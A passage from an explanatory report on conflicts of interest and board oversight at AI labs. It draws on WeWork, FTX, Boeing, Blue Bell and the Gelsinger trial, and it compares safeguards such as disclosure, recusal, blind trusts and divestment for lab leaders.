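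The reaction was harsh, and Scott Galloway, a New York University professor, told readers not to buy the shares. Within three weeks Neumann had returned the trademark payment and WeWork had named its first female director (Ali, 2019, *Amended S-1 Filing Shows Adam Neumann Returned $5.9 Million*). By the end of September Neumann had stepped down as chief executive and WeWork had withdrawn its share offering.

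Disclosure therefore helped to correct the problem, but WeWork said its private investors had already known about the deals. SoftBank had still completed a $6 billion investment in January. By August the company needed money from people with no stake in its earlier valuation, who could refuse and could see that others were refusing.

Investors' dislike of the insider deals is hard to separate from their dislike of the business. WeWork had never made a profit, and it lost about $900 million in the first half of 2019. The rent it paid to landlords in which Neumann had a stake was less than 0.5 per cent of that. The $5.9 million trademark payment was also tiny next to the company's losses, but it was easy to understand.

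Reversing a deal doesn't always leave an insider worse off. A letter to the SEC from WeWork's lawyers, Skadden (2019), describes a large shareholder, evidently Neumann, who gave up 9.4 million shares in August to settle a loan from the company. He also received the same number of "profits interests", which would pay out if the company's value rose far enough.

The conflicts of interest at WeWork are clear, but neither the filing nor the company's later failure shows that Neumann charged too much rent. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, four years after he stepped down and after the pandemic had emptied many offices.

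SpaceX is a counterexample, because investors bought $75 billion of its shares even though it disclosed much larger dealings with Valor and Musk had even more voting control.

Even investors who object to insider deals are protecting their own money, so they might not object to profitable deals that led a lab to test its models less carefully.

### FTX and Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that held its customers' money. He also owned about 90 per cent of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was also an FTX customer. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and John Ray, who had overseen Enron's bankruptcy, took over. *FTX's new CEO worked on Enron's bankruptcy* (Chapman, 2022) reports that Ray had never seen such a "complete failure" of corporate control. Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting, so there was often no board to inform or mislead.

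Ray's team published its first report on the failures in April 2023. The report described a group "tightly controlled by a small group of individuals" with little interest in oversight, as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *First Interim Report on FTX Failure*. According to Fortune (2023), the team also alleged that executives had joked about losing track of millions of dollars and cracked down on people who raised problems. The Block reported that Alameda allegedly had access to billions of dollars of customers' money but often struggled to understand its own positions.

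FTX's software had a safeguard that automatically closed an ordinary customer's trades if their losses came close to using up their collateral. At Bankman-Fried's criminal trial, FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that the software exempted Alameda from this and let its balance fall as far as $65 billion below zero. Alameda could therefore keep withdrawing after its own money was gone, and what it withdrew came from other customers' deposits.

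An audit committee that reviewed only contracts could have missed this, because the favour was a setting in a computer program. AI labs could also favour an insider's company without signing anything, for example by giving it early access to a model or a better place in the queue for chips. Musk did a favour of this kind when he let X take chips reserved for Tesla, though he was open with the supplier about it and had a business reason.

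FTX's customers were missing about $8 billion. By April 2023 Ray's team had secured more than $1.4 billion of digital assets and identified another $1.7 billion, according to CoinGeek. The group's other investments, including a stake in Anthropic, later helped repay people. Most customers were due to get back more than their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, but they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

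Ray's team was trying to recover money from FTX's former leaders, so it had a reason to describe them harshly. But a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and several of his closest colleagues pleaded guilty. Fastow pleaded guilty to crimes at Enron. These crimes are not evidence about AI lab leaders, whose known outside holdings raise questions about conflicts of interest, not theft.

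The labs also have many of the checks that FTX lacked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards meet and include independent directors, and Anthropic and SpaceX publish audited accounts. FTX is a more relevant warning for young companies whose founders have not yet set up those checks, or for companies whose founder is powerful enough to ignore them.

### Would the same failures affect safety?

Enron's investors and FTX's customers lost money, but none of these cases involved a decision about physical or technical safety, such as whether a dangerous product was ready for release. The cases therefore can't show that an insider's deal would change such a decision.

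Some of Enron's habits could still do harm in a safety review. A committee might spend 15 minutes on a list of tests marked "passed", or assume that someone more senior had read the full results. Those mistakes would be harder to correct at an AI lab, because no single document could show directors whether a new model is safe. Powers and Troubh thought Enron's directors could simply have asked Fastow for his tax return from the partnerships, which would have shown what he was earning. An AI lab's directors would need people who understood the tests and didn't depend on the chief executive for their jobs. The boards of Boeing and the ice cream maker Blue Bell faced questions of physical safety, though insiders' deals were not the issue.

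## What happened when other boards failed to watch safety?

Enron's directors approved deals they should have refused. Stockholders of Blue Bell and Boeing instead accused their directors of never arranging to be told about dangers in the companies' products. Both lawsuits relied on the oversight duty, which requires directors to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them and to act on those reports.

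Neither lawsuit was about a leader's outside holdings. The closest precedent for someone with a financial stake making safety decisions comes from medicine. In 1999, a teenager died in a gene therapy trial, and the scientist in charge of the programme owned a large part of a gene therapy company.

### The Caremark decision

Lawyers often call the oversight duty the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid doctors for advice and research. Some of those doctors also prescribed its products. US law forbids companies to pay for referrals of patients on the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes. Prosecutors alleged that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to favour a growth hormone that Caremark marketed. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Its stockholders sued the directors to recover the money.

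A 1963 Delaware ruling had suggested that directors needn't look for wrongdoing unless they had a reason to suspect it. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, thought this was no longer enough. Directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information, including about whether the company is obeying the law. They can decide how detailed that system should be.

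To win, a stockholder would have to show that the directors knew or should have known about violations of the law, made no good-faith effort to stop them, and thereby caused the company's loss. If the directors were unaware of the problem, the stockholder would have to show a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system.

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Even a poor reporting system is usually enough of a defence, because it shows that the directors tried. He thought the high standard was good for stockholders, since capable people might refuse to join boards if a subordinate's crime could ruin them. Caremark's directors already had an ethics committee and advice from lawyers that the contracts were legal. Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

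The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in 2006 and treated a failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty. This increased directors' legal risk, because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Allen also pointed out that nobody had accused Caremark's directors of self-dealing or suspect motives. A conflict of interest could therefore make an oversight claim easier to win. If a lab's chief executive owned a third of a supplier and ignored warnings about its security, a stockholder could argue that the failure was deliberate and cite the stake as the motive.

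### Blue Bell

Blue Bell had revenue of about $850 million and sold only ice cream. In early 2015, an outbreak of the dangerous bacterium listeria forced it to recall all its products, close all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people died. Mondaq reports that the company survived on rescue financing that greatly diluted its existing owners.

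In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers at an ice cream company had received ten reports of listeria in the year before an outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case summary. A stockholder, Jack Marchand, inspected the board's minutes for that year and found no mention of the reports. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* explains that the board had set aside no regular time for food safety and did not require managers to pass on important reports. Managers could therefore decide whether to tell the directors about contamination.

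A lower court dismissed Marchand's claim because Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the case in 2019. According to JD Supra, nominal compliance with food regulations didn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety. A judge could infer bad faith if directors made no effort to stay informed about "a compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation" (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

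The justices also doubted that one director, W. J. Rankin, could judge the chief executive impartially. The chief executive's family had supported Rankin's career at Blue Bell and helped raise money for a college building named after him. Gratitude can compromise a director who has no financial stake in a decision, and a register of investments would not reveal it.

Marchand built his case largely on what the board minutes left out. Under Delaware law, stockholders can still get minutes far more easily than emails, so a board's complete failure to discuss safety would be easier to expose than a leader's private reason for cutting a test short.

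The 2019 ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue. A five-day trial was due to begin on 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), which called it the first to test the limits of oversight claims. It is unclear whether the judge has since ruled. Another oversight case, over Facebook users' privacy, reached trial in July 2025, but Meta's current and former leaders settled on the second day. Lawyers therefore know about the duty mostly from rulings on what stockholders alleged, and know much less about what stockholders would have to prove.

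### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors and officers, and on 7 September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn allowed the oversight claim against the directors to go ahead.

At that stage Zurn had to accept the stockholders' account of the facts. On that account, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular time on its agenda to discuss it. There was no established way for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors. Managers sometimes told the board about safety, but they chose when and what to tell it.

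The stockholders also alleged that the directors had failed to treat the first crash as a warning. The board largely accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not begin its own investigation. The 737 MAX kept flying until after the second crash, more than four months later.

The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement. The directors' insurers would pay the money to the company, minus legal fees, according to a notice from Boeing. Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* reported beforehand that the directors were not expected to admit wrongdoing. A judge approved the deal, which also included safety reforms, in February 2022, according to Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*.

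Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, from a law firm that represented the investors, lists the reforms. Boeing agreed to:

- appoint an ombudsperson for five years to hear employees' safety concerns
- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with relevant expertise
- require its chief safety and compliance officers to report to the board's safety committee
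- keep the jobs of chief executive and board chair separate
- tell the public about its safety programmes

The settlement was a weak deterrent, because insurance covered it and it recovered little more than 1 per cent of the more than $20 billion that the crashes cost Boeing. The passengers' families received nothing from this case and had to seek compensation separately, because the claim belonged to Boeing.

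The reforms probably matter more, but they have limits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. One accident can't show that the reforms failed, but even directors who receive good reports depend on the people building the aircraft.

The investors accused Boeing's leaders of replacing a culture of safety engineering with one of "financial engineering". Their complaint was that the leaders put the company's profits first, and it didn't depend on anyone's stake in a supplier. The case is therefore more comparable to AI lab leaders owning billions of dollars of their own lab's shares than to Altman's stake in Helion.

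### Do executives have the same duty?

In January 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the oversight duty applies to officers who are not directors, which had been uncertain. In the lawsuit, McDonald's stockholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had allowed a culture of sexual harassment to develop and had harassed employees himself. Goodwin (2023) describes the ruling as the first in Delaware to hold expressly that officers owe the duty.

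*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that officers must look for serious warnings within their own area and either deal with them or report them upward. An officer who has credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it, even if another department is responsible. But stockholders must prove bad faith, so an officer who carelessly misses a warning is not liable.

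The ruling matters for AI labs because many of the people who run their safety testing have no seat on the board. If a lab's head of security learned that hackers had broken into a supplier and deliberately kept this from the directors, stockholders could sue that person. They could also sue a chief executive who told the head of security to stay quiet.

Such a case would be difficult to get to trial. On 1 March 2023 the same judge dismissed the rest of the McDonald's lawsuit, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The board had the right to decide whether to pursue the company's claim against Fairhurst, and the stockholders had not shown that the directors were unable to decide impartially.

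### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder, OTC deficiency, which stops the body from removing ammonia properly. Many babies with the severe form die soon after birth, but Gelsinger had a milder form that he controlled with medicine and a low-protein diet. He volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which the researchers did not expect to cure him. It tested whether a modified cold virus could safely carry a working copy of the OTC gene into the liver.

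On 13 September 1999 they gave him one of the highest doses in the trial. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

James Wilson directed the university's gene therapy institute and had founded Genovo, a company that provided roughly a fifth of the institute's budget and had rights to commercialise some of its discoveries. Wilson held up to 30 per cent of Genovo in non-voting shares, and the university had a much smaller stake. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, the year after Gelsinger died, Wilson's shares were reportedly worth about $13.5 million and the university's about $1.4 million.

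The university knew about this conflict from the start. Its conflict-of-interest committee examined the arrangement in 1995, and members asked how Wilson could make impartial decisions about research that might affect the company. The committee allowed the arrangement with conditions. Wilson could not run Genovo, and he had to leave recruiting patients, obtaining their consent and treating them to other doctors. The consent form also stated that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome.

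These conditions kept Wilson away from patients but left him in charge of much of the programme. As the trial's sponsor in its dealings with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he was responsible for giving the regulator safety information. Altman's recusal over Reddit was similarly incomplete, since he still took part in the negotiations.

The FDA investigated and found serious lapses:

- Several earlier patients had suffered liver reactions that the researchers should have reported promptly, and that should have made them pause the trial.
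- Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before treatment was above the limit in the trial's rules. The university replied that he had met the limit when he enrolled.
- The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus.

In January 2000 the FDA stopped all of the institute's human trials. Gelsinger's family sued that September and settled within two months for an undisclosed sum. In 2005 the university and a participating children's hospital in Washington each paid the US government a little over $500,000 to settle allegations that researchers had made false statements about the trial. Wilson accepted restrictions that kept him from leading human trials until 2010. Neither the institutions nor the researchers admitted wrongdoing.

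### Did money cause the lapses?

The financial stakes and the lapses are both well documented, but the connection between them is disputed. Wilson said that money had not influenced him and that scientific achievement and recognition drove him. The university pointed out that the US government, not Genovo, had funded the trial.

Gelsinger's father, Paul, at first defended the researchers. He changed his mind after learning about the earlier liver reactions and the monkeys, and came to believe that financial interests had contributed to his son's death. The legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (no relation to the scientist) used documents from the family's lawsuit to argue in 2010 that money and prestige had both influenced the trial.

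The strongest evidence against blaming Wilson's shares is that similar reporting lapses were common elsewhere. After Gelsinger died, the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, asked other researchers about trials that used the same type of virus. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly, as the agency's rules required. Some of these researchers also had links to companies, so the figures don't rule out money as a cause, but they make it hard to attribute the failure of Wilson's team to his shares.

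It would help to know whether Wilson's institute reported problems more slowly in trials that could affect Genovo than in others. Without that comparison, a reasonable conclusion is that the stake may have contributed, along with ambition and lax habits. Wilson's own explanation isn't very reassuring, because people on a flat fee also leaned towards their side in the valuation experiments described earlier. A scientist who badly wants a treatment to work may misjudge its risks even without owning shares.

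The case still shows that disclosure offers little protection when it leaves out what people need to know. Gelsinger's consent form disclosed that Wilson had a financial interest, but not that monkeys had died. Knowing about the deaths would have helped him much more in deciding whether to take part.

### What would an AI lab's board need to hear?

Ice cream was Blue Bell's only product, so food safety was obviously critical to its business. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from AI models, so a similar argument applies to model safety. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, escaped its test environment or was stolen could do the lab enormous damage.

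But a lab's directors could reply that the cases are about obeying the law. Aircraft makers and food companies work under detailed safety rules, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business risks. AI companies have had far fewer rules, but a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. If a lab promised eight weeks of tests in its plan and its chief executive cut them to four, a stockholder could argue that the board had failed to monitor compliance with a specific law.

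Blue Bell, Boeing and the Gelsinger trial suggest which reports a lab's board should receive without having to ask.

| Report the board would need | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Test results that exceed the lab's own risk limits | Blue Bell's managers allegedly kept ten listeria reports from the board |
| Changes to planned tests, with the reasons | Researchers treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit |
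| Accidents and near misses | The FDA learned late about earlier patients' liver reactions |
| Safety objections from staff | Boeing allegedly had no established way for complaints to reach its directors |

Directors would not learn about a leader's investments from any of these reports. If a lab put a model on a supplier's machines after a weak security review, the board would need to see the review alongside the leader's stake in that supplier. OpenAI has separate committees for conflicts and safety, which could make that harder.

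Delaware's oversight rulings would give less help at xAI, because they don't bind anyone applying Texas law to its parent, SpaceX.

### Who controls the reports?

Managers at Blue Bell and Boeing chose what the directors heard. At Penn, the person responsible for reporting safety problems to the regulator had a large stake in a related company. An AI lab's chief executive can have both kinds of influence by setting the budgets of the people who test models and by summarising their findings for the board.

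OpenAI's old board relied on Altman, or on chance, for information it needed. Helen Toner, then a director, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Nobody has shown that Altman's investments were the reason the board wasn't told.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is much more than Blue Bell's board had, and it would probably defeat a claim that OpenAI had no reporting system at all. But the committee may still not hear bad news in time. The server crash that preceded the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of near miss that a good reporting system should pass on to the committee immediately, before any tests resume.

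A leader with a conflict of interest could distort such a system without lying, for example by describing a security breach as minor, sending the details to a different committee, or waiting until after a release to mention it. Directors could detect this more easily if the head of safety were able to speak to them without the leader present.

But if technical staff reported everything directly to the board, part-time directors couldn't read it all, because a large lab may run thousands of tests on one model. Someone has to choose the important results, and that person's job should not depend on a leader who gains from an early release.

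### A well-informed board can still take the risk

Directors who listen to a safety warning can still decide to take the risk without breaching their oversight duty. Suppose a lab's testers tell the board that a new model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling a major cyberattack. The directors question the testers for two days, consider the consequences of a delay, and vote to release the model. If they acted in good faith and broke no law, a stockholder would have almost no oversight claim, even if the attack happened a week later.

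Allen wrote that a judge who thinks a decision was "stupid" or even "egregious" can't hold directors liable for it if they made an honest effort to inform themselves and act in the company's interest. He worried that judges and juries would be bad at second-guessing business decisions. That concern applies strongly to AI, where experts disagree widely about how dangerous a model is. This limit on liability also means that the duty works best against mistakes made out of ignorance, but AI labs may make their worst mistakes when they are well informed.

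The company's interest is also narrower than the public's. In a lawsuit against Meta's leaders, a Delaware court rejected an investor's argument that directors must consider how their decisions affect stockholders' other investments. Directors owe their duties to their own firm. If stockholders can't make directors consider losses outside the firm, other people harmed by a model are unlikely to be able to make directors consider their losses under the same law. OpenAI's rule that safety decisions must consider only its mission goes further, but it comes from the company's charter, not the oversight duty.

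Directors must respond to a warning, but their response need not be the best one available. When McDonald's directors learned about the harassment, they hired consultants and introduced new policies and training. Laster dismissed the claim that they had ignored the problem, because their efforts showed good faith whether or not they were enough. By the same reasoning, if a lab's directors received an alarming test result, they could probably meet the duty by ordering another review and some extra safeguards, even if they then released the model on schedule.

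## Which safeguards work, and would they fit an AI lab?

Even if directors hear every safety warning, they may still depend on a chief executive who would profit from ignoring it. They can find out what the chief executive owns, exclude them from certain decisions, or insist that they sell the investments that create a conflict. The US government uses all three approaches with its own officials. If an ethics officer finds a conflict in an official's financial disclosure, the remedies include recusal, a waiver, a special trust, selling the asset and resigning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure*.

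The table lists the main safeguards, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Safeguard | What it does | How it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the board | Lets directors weigh the leader's advice | The leader omits a holding or mentions it too late | Paperwork |
| Public disclosure | Lets investors, staff and journalists check too | High thresholds leave out large stakes | Privacy |
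| Recusal | Keeps the leader out of a decision | The leader influences it earlier, or through subordinates | The lab loses the leader's knowledge |
| Approval by disinterested directors with outside advice | Has people with no stake compare the alternatives | Managers control what the directors see | Fees and delay |
| Blind trust | Replaces the leader's holdings with ones the leader can't identify | The leader knows what went in | Fees and loss of control |
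| Ban on new investments | Prevents new conflicts | Old stakes remain, and boards grant exceptions | Some candidates may refuse the job |
| Divestment | Removes the financial interest | The leader buys something similar | Tax, and perhaps a low price |

The order depends on the holding. For a large stake in one private company, a strict recusal does more than a blind trust.

### A much lower threshold

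Researchers with grants from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, work under a stricter disclosure rule than Item 404. *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) is meant to provide "a reasonable expectation" that financial conflicts will not bias the research. Researchers must tell their university about significant financial interests related to their professional responsibilities, including those their families hold.

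Shares in a listed company are significant if they and any payments from the company in the past year total more than $5,000, as Boys Town's *Financial Conflict of Interest in Research* explains. Any shares in a private company are significant. The university decides whether the interest could affect the research. If so, it must write a plan for managing the conflict, which might require an independent monitor or the sale of the shares. The $5,000 threshold was generally $10,000 until a 2011 revision, which also gave the public access to some of the information about these interests, according to PolicyMed's *National Institutes of Health Final Rule on Conflict of Interest Summary* (2011).

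A government-funded scientist who owns $6,000 of shares in a chip supplier would have to report them if they related to the scientist's work, but Item 404 could let a lab omit an executive's $9 billion stake from its filing.

The research rule also requires disclosure before any deal arises. A similar rule would have required Altman to give OpenAI's old board a list of his investments. When a leader has invested in hundreds of start-ups, as Altman has, the lab might keep the full list private and publish only the leader's stakes in its suppliers, customers, competitors and outside testers.

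But universities can be weak supervisors. An earlier version of the rule was in force when Jesse Gelsinger died, and the university that ran the trial had its own small stake in James Wilson's company. The rule covers researchers' interests, not the institution's. The directors of an AI lab could be in a similar position if they own shares in the lab.

The evidence for public disclosure is stronger than the evidence for disclosing a conflict only to the person being advised. Lu found that large American companies made fewer insider deals after the SEC tightened its disclosure rules. In several experiments, however, advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. A lab's board still needs to be told about leaders' investments, because it can't arrange a recusal over a holding it doesn't know about.

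### Recusal backed by criminal law

Recusal is a legal duty for most US federal officials. Under section 208 of the criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), they commit a crime if they take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The law also counts the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners, and of any organisation the official helps run.

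Taking part includes giving advice or making a recommendation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disqualifying financial interests* (2011) also counts actively supervising a subordinate who works on the matter. Altman's recusal over Helion was much narrower, because it began only after he had vouched for the deal to OpenAI's board. Section 208 doesn't apply to private companies, so he broke no federal ethics law, but an official who did the same could be committing a crime.

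The federal rule would also cover Altman's position at Merge Labs, where he sits on the board but owns no shares. In one of the regulation's examples, an official who serves without pay on the board of a charity, Kinder World, must stay out of any decision on its grant application.

To get a waiver, officials must disclose the interest in full, and the person responsible for appointing them must decide in writing, beforehand, that it is too small to be likely to affect their work. The public can request a copy of the waiver. Members of advisory committees face a looser test and can take part if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. By Altman's account, OpenAI's board had a similar reason for letting him help negotiate with Reddit, but a full-time official with a $600 million stake in the other side could not have received a waiver on that ground.

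In another of the regulation's examples, an assistant secretary who chooses her own work owns a holiday property beside land that may become part of a national park. She can recuse herself simply by not working on the matter, but the regulation suggests that she also notify her superior and subordinates in writing, so that her staff don't raise it with her. A lab's chief executive would need to do at least as much, since almost everyone at the company reports to them.

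It is hard to say how well section 208 works. TRAC, which tracks federal prosecutions, listed two prosecutions under the section in fiscal 2026 as of August. That could mean officials obey the law or prosecutors seldom enforce it. The law also doesn't cover the president or vice president, so it provides little experience with recusing the person at the very top.

### Advisers who answer to the directors

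Disinterested directors can approve a deal and still know too little about it, as Enron's did. Tesla's directors got a lower price for SolarCity because of their bank's due diligence, but Musk's private contact with the bank made its advice less independent.

The advisers should therefore answer only to the disinterested directors. An AI lab would need technical experts as well as a bank. If the lab was choosing a company to host its models, for example, a bank could compare the prices, but only security experts could judge which bidder was most likely to protect the model weights from theft. The experts' fees would be tiny next to a $20 billion contract. Independent experts could be harder to find in a field as small as fusion, where many of the people who understand the technology work for a start-up or have invested in one.

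### Why a blind trust wouldn't hide Helion

In a federal blind trust, an official hands assets to an independent bank or trust company, which sells them and buys others without telling the official what it bought. The official learns only the total value of their interest in the trust, and over time no longer knows which decisions would make them richer.

The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *The Qualified Trust Program* explains that an asset placed in a blind trust remains a potential conflict of interest until the trustee sells it or its value falls below $1,000. If Altman put his Helion shares into such a trust, he would know they were there. He would also have a good idea of their value, because Helion's funding rounds make the news and the shares would make up most of the trust's total. The trustee could sell them only if someone wanted to buy a very large stake in a private company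 that had not yet sold any electricity.

Another kind of federal trust avoids this problem by accepting only a diversified set of easily sold assets, with none making up more than 5 per cent of the total. Altman's Helion stake, worth roughly $4.6 billion, would not qualify because private shares are hard to sell. It would also need to be part of a portfolio worth at least $92 billion to stay within the 5 per cent limit.

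A blind trust could suit a lab leader with a broad mix of listed technology shares, but the government's experience suggests that few people would choose one. The ethics office says very few of these trusts exist in the executive branch and calls them potentially burdensome and expensive.

### Banning new stakes

No law bars all federal employees from owning a particular kind of asset, but individual agencies can ban holdings that would make a reasonable person doubt their staff's impartiality. These bans can cover spouses and young children. The Federal Reserve barred its senior officials from buying individual shares in 2022, after criticism of trading by two of its regional bank presidents. Section 208 already applied to both presidents, so the Fed evidently thought recusal was not enough.

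At an AI lab, a ban on personal investments might cover companies in chips, energy, data centres, training data and model testing. If OpenAI had banned its chief executive from investing in energy companies in 2019, Altman could not have invested $375 million in Helion two years later. But Helion, which works on clean energy, might then have raised much less, because his money made up three quarters of the funding round.

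Bans are easy to get around. Enron's code of conduct prohibited Fastow's arrangement until the chief executive waived the rule. A leader could also invest through a relative's fund, or help a friend's company in the hope of a later reward. A ban would be more reliable if only disinterested directors could grant exceptions and the lab had to publish each one.

### Selling what a leader already owns

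Divestment is the most complete remedy for an outside holding, but a forced sale can be expensive. Federal officials who sell to comply with ethics rules can postpone their capital gains tax. To qualify, they must obtain a certificate before the sale, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certificates of Divestiture* (2014), and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, offers these certificates only to people in the executive branch and the judiciary, so a lab leader can't get one.

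If Altman sold a $4.6 billion Helion stake that had cost him $400 million, he would owe about $1 billion in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 per cent. Congress could extend the relief, which only postpones the tax, to AI executives, though voters might still object to a tax break for billionaires.

Finding buyers could be the bigger problem. Helion's June 2026 funding round raised $465 million, about a tenth of the value of Altman's stake. Buyers might also wonder whether he was selling because he knew OpenAI would never buy much of Helion's electricity. He could sell gradually, perhaps a portion in each new round, but much of his conflict of interest would remain for years.

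A binding promise to give all future gains to charity would be cheaper. Altman would then have no financial reason to push Helion's value above its current level. But he would still lose money if it fell, so he would still have a reason to avoid a long pause in AI development that would hurt Helion.

### Where an ordinary recusal stops

Suppose again that a lab's chief executive owns a third of a power company, and the lab wants to buy electricity from it. The chief executive stays out of the negotiations and the finance chief handles them. But the finance chief knows about the stake, and the chief executive sets the finance chief's pay, so the finance chief may accept a high price without anyone suggesting it.

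As chief executive, Altman also continues to help plan OpenAI's data centres, which determine how much electricity the lab needs. OpenAI's talks with Helion in March 2026 covered 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*.

A year after the lab signs the contract, its testers find a serious problem and ask for a six-month halt to training. A halt would leave much of the electricity unused, and investors might expect the power company to sell less in future. The chief executive can still lead the discussion, because the recusal covered only the contract.

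Copying section 208 into the lab's rules might not solve this. It applies only when a decision would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, which excludes effects that depend on speculative events. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) treats a regulation that affects only meat-packing companies as specific enough to disqualify an official who owns shares in one, but treats a safety rule for every employer in the country as too broad to do so.

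By analogy, a lab leader with shares in a chip company would have to stay out of a decision to stop using that company's chips. A decision to pause all training would be harder to classify, because its effect on the chip company might depend on whether other customers bought the spare chips. Most decisions to delay a single model would probably fall outside the rule.

The contract could change that. In another of the regulation's examples, a university researcher can't help a government committee evaluate a dialysis device, because the university would have to do more tests if the committee raised concerns. Similarly, if a lab paid a supplier for every hour that customers used a model, delaying the model would directly reduce the payments.

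### What a broader recusal would have to say

To cover safety decisions, a recusal would need terms such as these:

- A named executive handles all dealings with the supplier and reports to the audit committee about them. The committee decides that executive's pay and whether to dismiss them.
- The chief executive gives no advice about the supplier, including about its security, unless the disinterested directors ask for it in writing. The directors keep a record of the answer.
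- Staff who don't depend on the chief executive for their pay estimate how much power and computing the lab needs.
- Before a decision to release, delay or pause, the audit committee tells the safety committee whether the choice could significantly change the value of the chief executive's stake.
- If it could, the testers report directly to the disinterested directors. The chief executive may answer questions but may not edit the report, choose the options or vote.
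- The chief executive may always order an immediate halt. Only the disinterested directors can end it.
- Any exception requires written reasons in advance, and the lab publishes them.

The chief executive keeps the right to order a halt because a strict recusal could otherwise prevent them from quickly stopping a dangerous model. A leader who owned part of a competitor might abuse this right, but the directors could reverse the halt, whereas they couldn't recall a model that had been stolen or openly released.

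The lab would also have to define a significant change. Under section 208 the dollar amount doesn't matter, but that standard would exclude a leader with many investments from much of the lab's business. A threshold of 1 per cent of the leader's wealth might work better. For someone with a $5 billion fortune, including $4 billion in a power company, the threshold would be $50 million, or a 1.25 per cent change in the value of the stake. Delaying one model by a month probably wouldn't change the power company's value that much, but a year's pause might.

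OpenAI would also need to define which decisions concern safety. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general already define safety and security issues to include everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do and decide in that role. That definition is a useful starting point, but a recusal rule based on it alone might not cover a manager's decision to shorten a test before the committee saw the results.

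These terms would work best for a leader with one or two relevant holdings. Altman spends so much time on energy and computing power that recusal from both would take away much of his job. Federal agencies can require officials to sell a holding that substantially conflicts with their duties. A lab could likewise require a sale when recusal would leave its chief executive unable to do the job properly.

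The terms would also fit Anthropic, but it would first have to collect a list of its leaders' outside holdings, which are mostly unknown. It could also use the rule about pay to ensure that someone other than Daniela Amodei sets her husband's pay and assesses his safety work. SpaceX's directors could adopt all these terms, but Musk has enough votes to replace most of the directors if they tried to enforce the terms against him.

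### What people have proposed for AI labs

Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025. They called for OpenAI's leaders to be "carefully vetted for integrity and conflicts of interest" and for the company to keep its limits on investors' profits. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the two groups collected evidence from more than 200 sources, and that some board members who oversaw the restructuring had significant potential conflicts themselves. Both groups are fierce critics of OpenAI, but they say they took no money from its competitors.

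Vetting makes most sense before a lab appoints someone. But Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, and his stakes in its suppliers and the value of those stakes have changed a lot since then, so he would need to be vetted every year and whenever he made a relevant investment.

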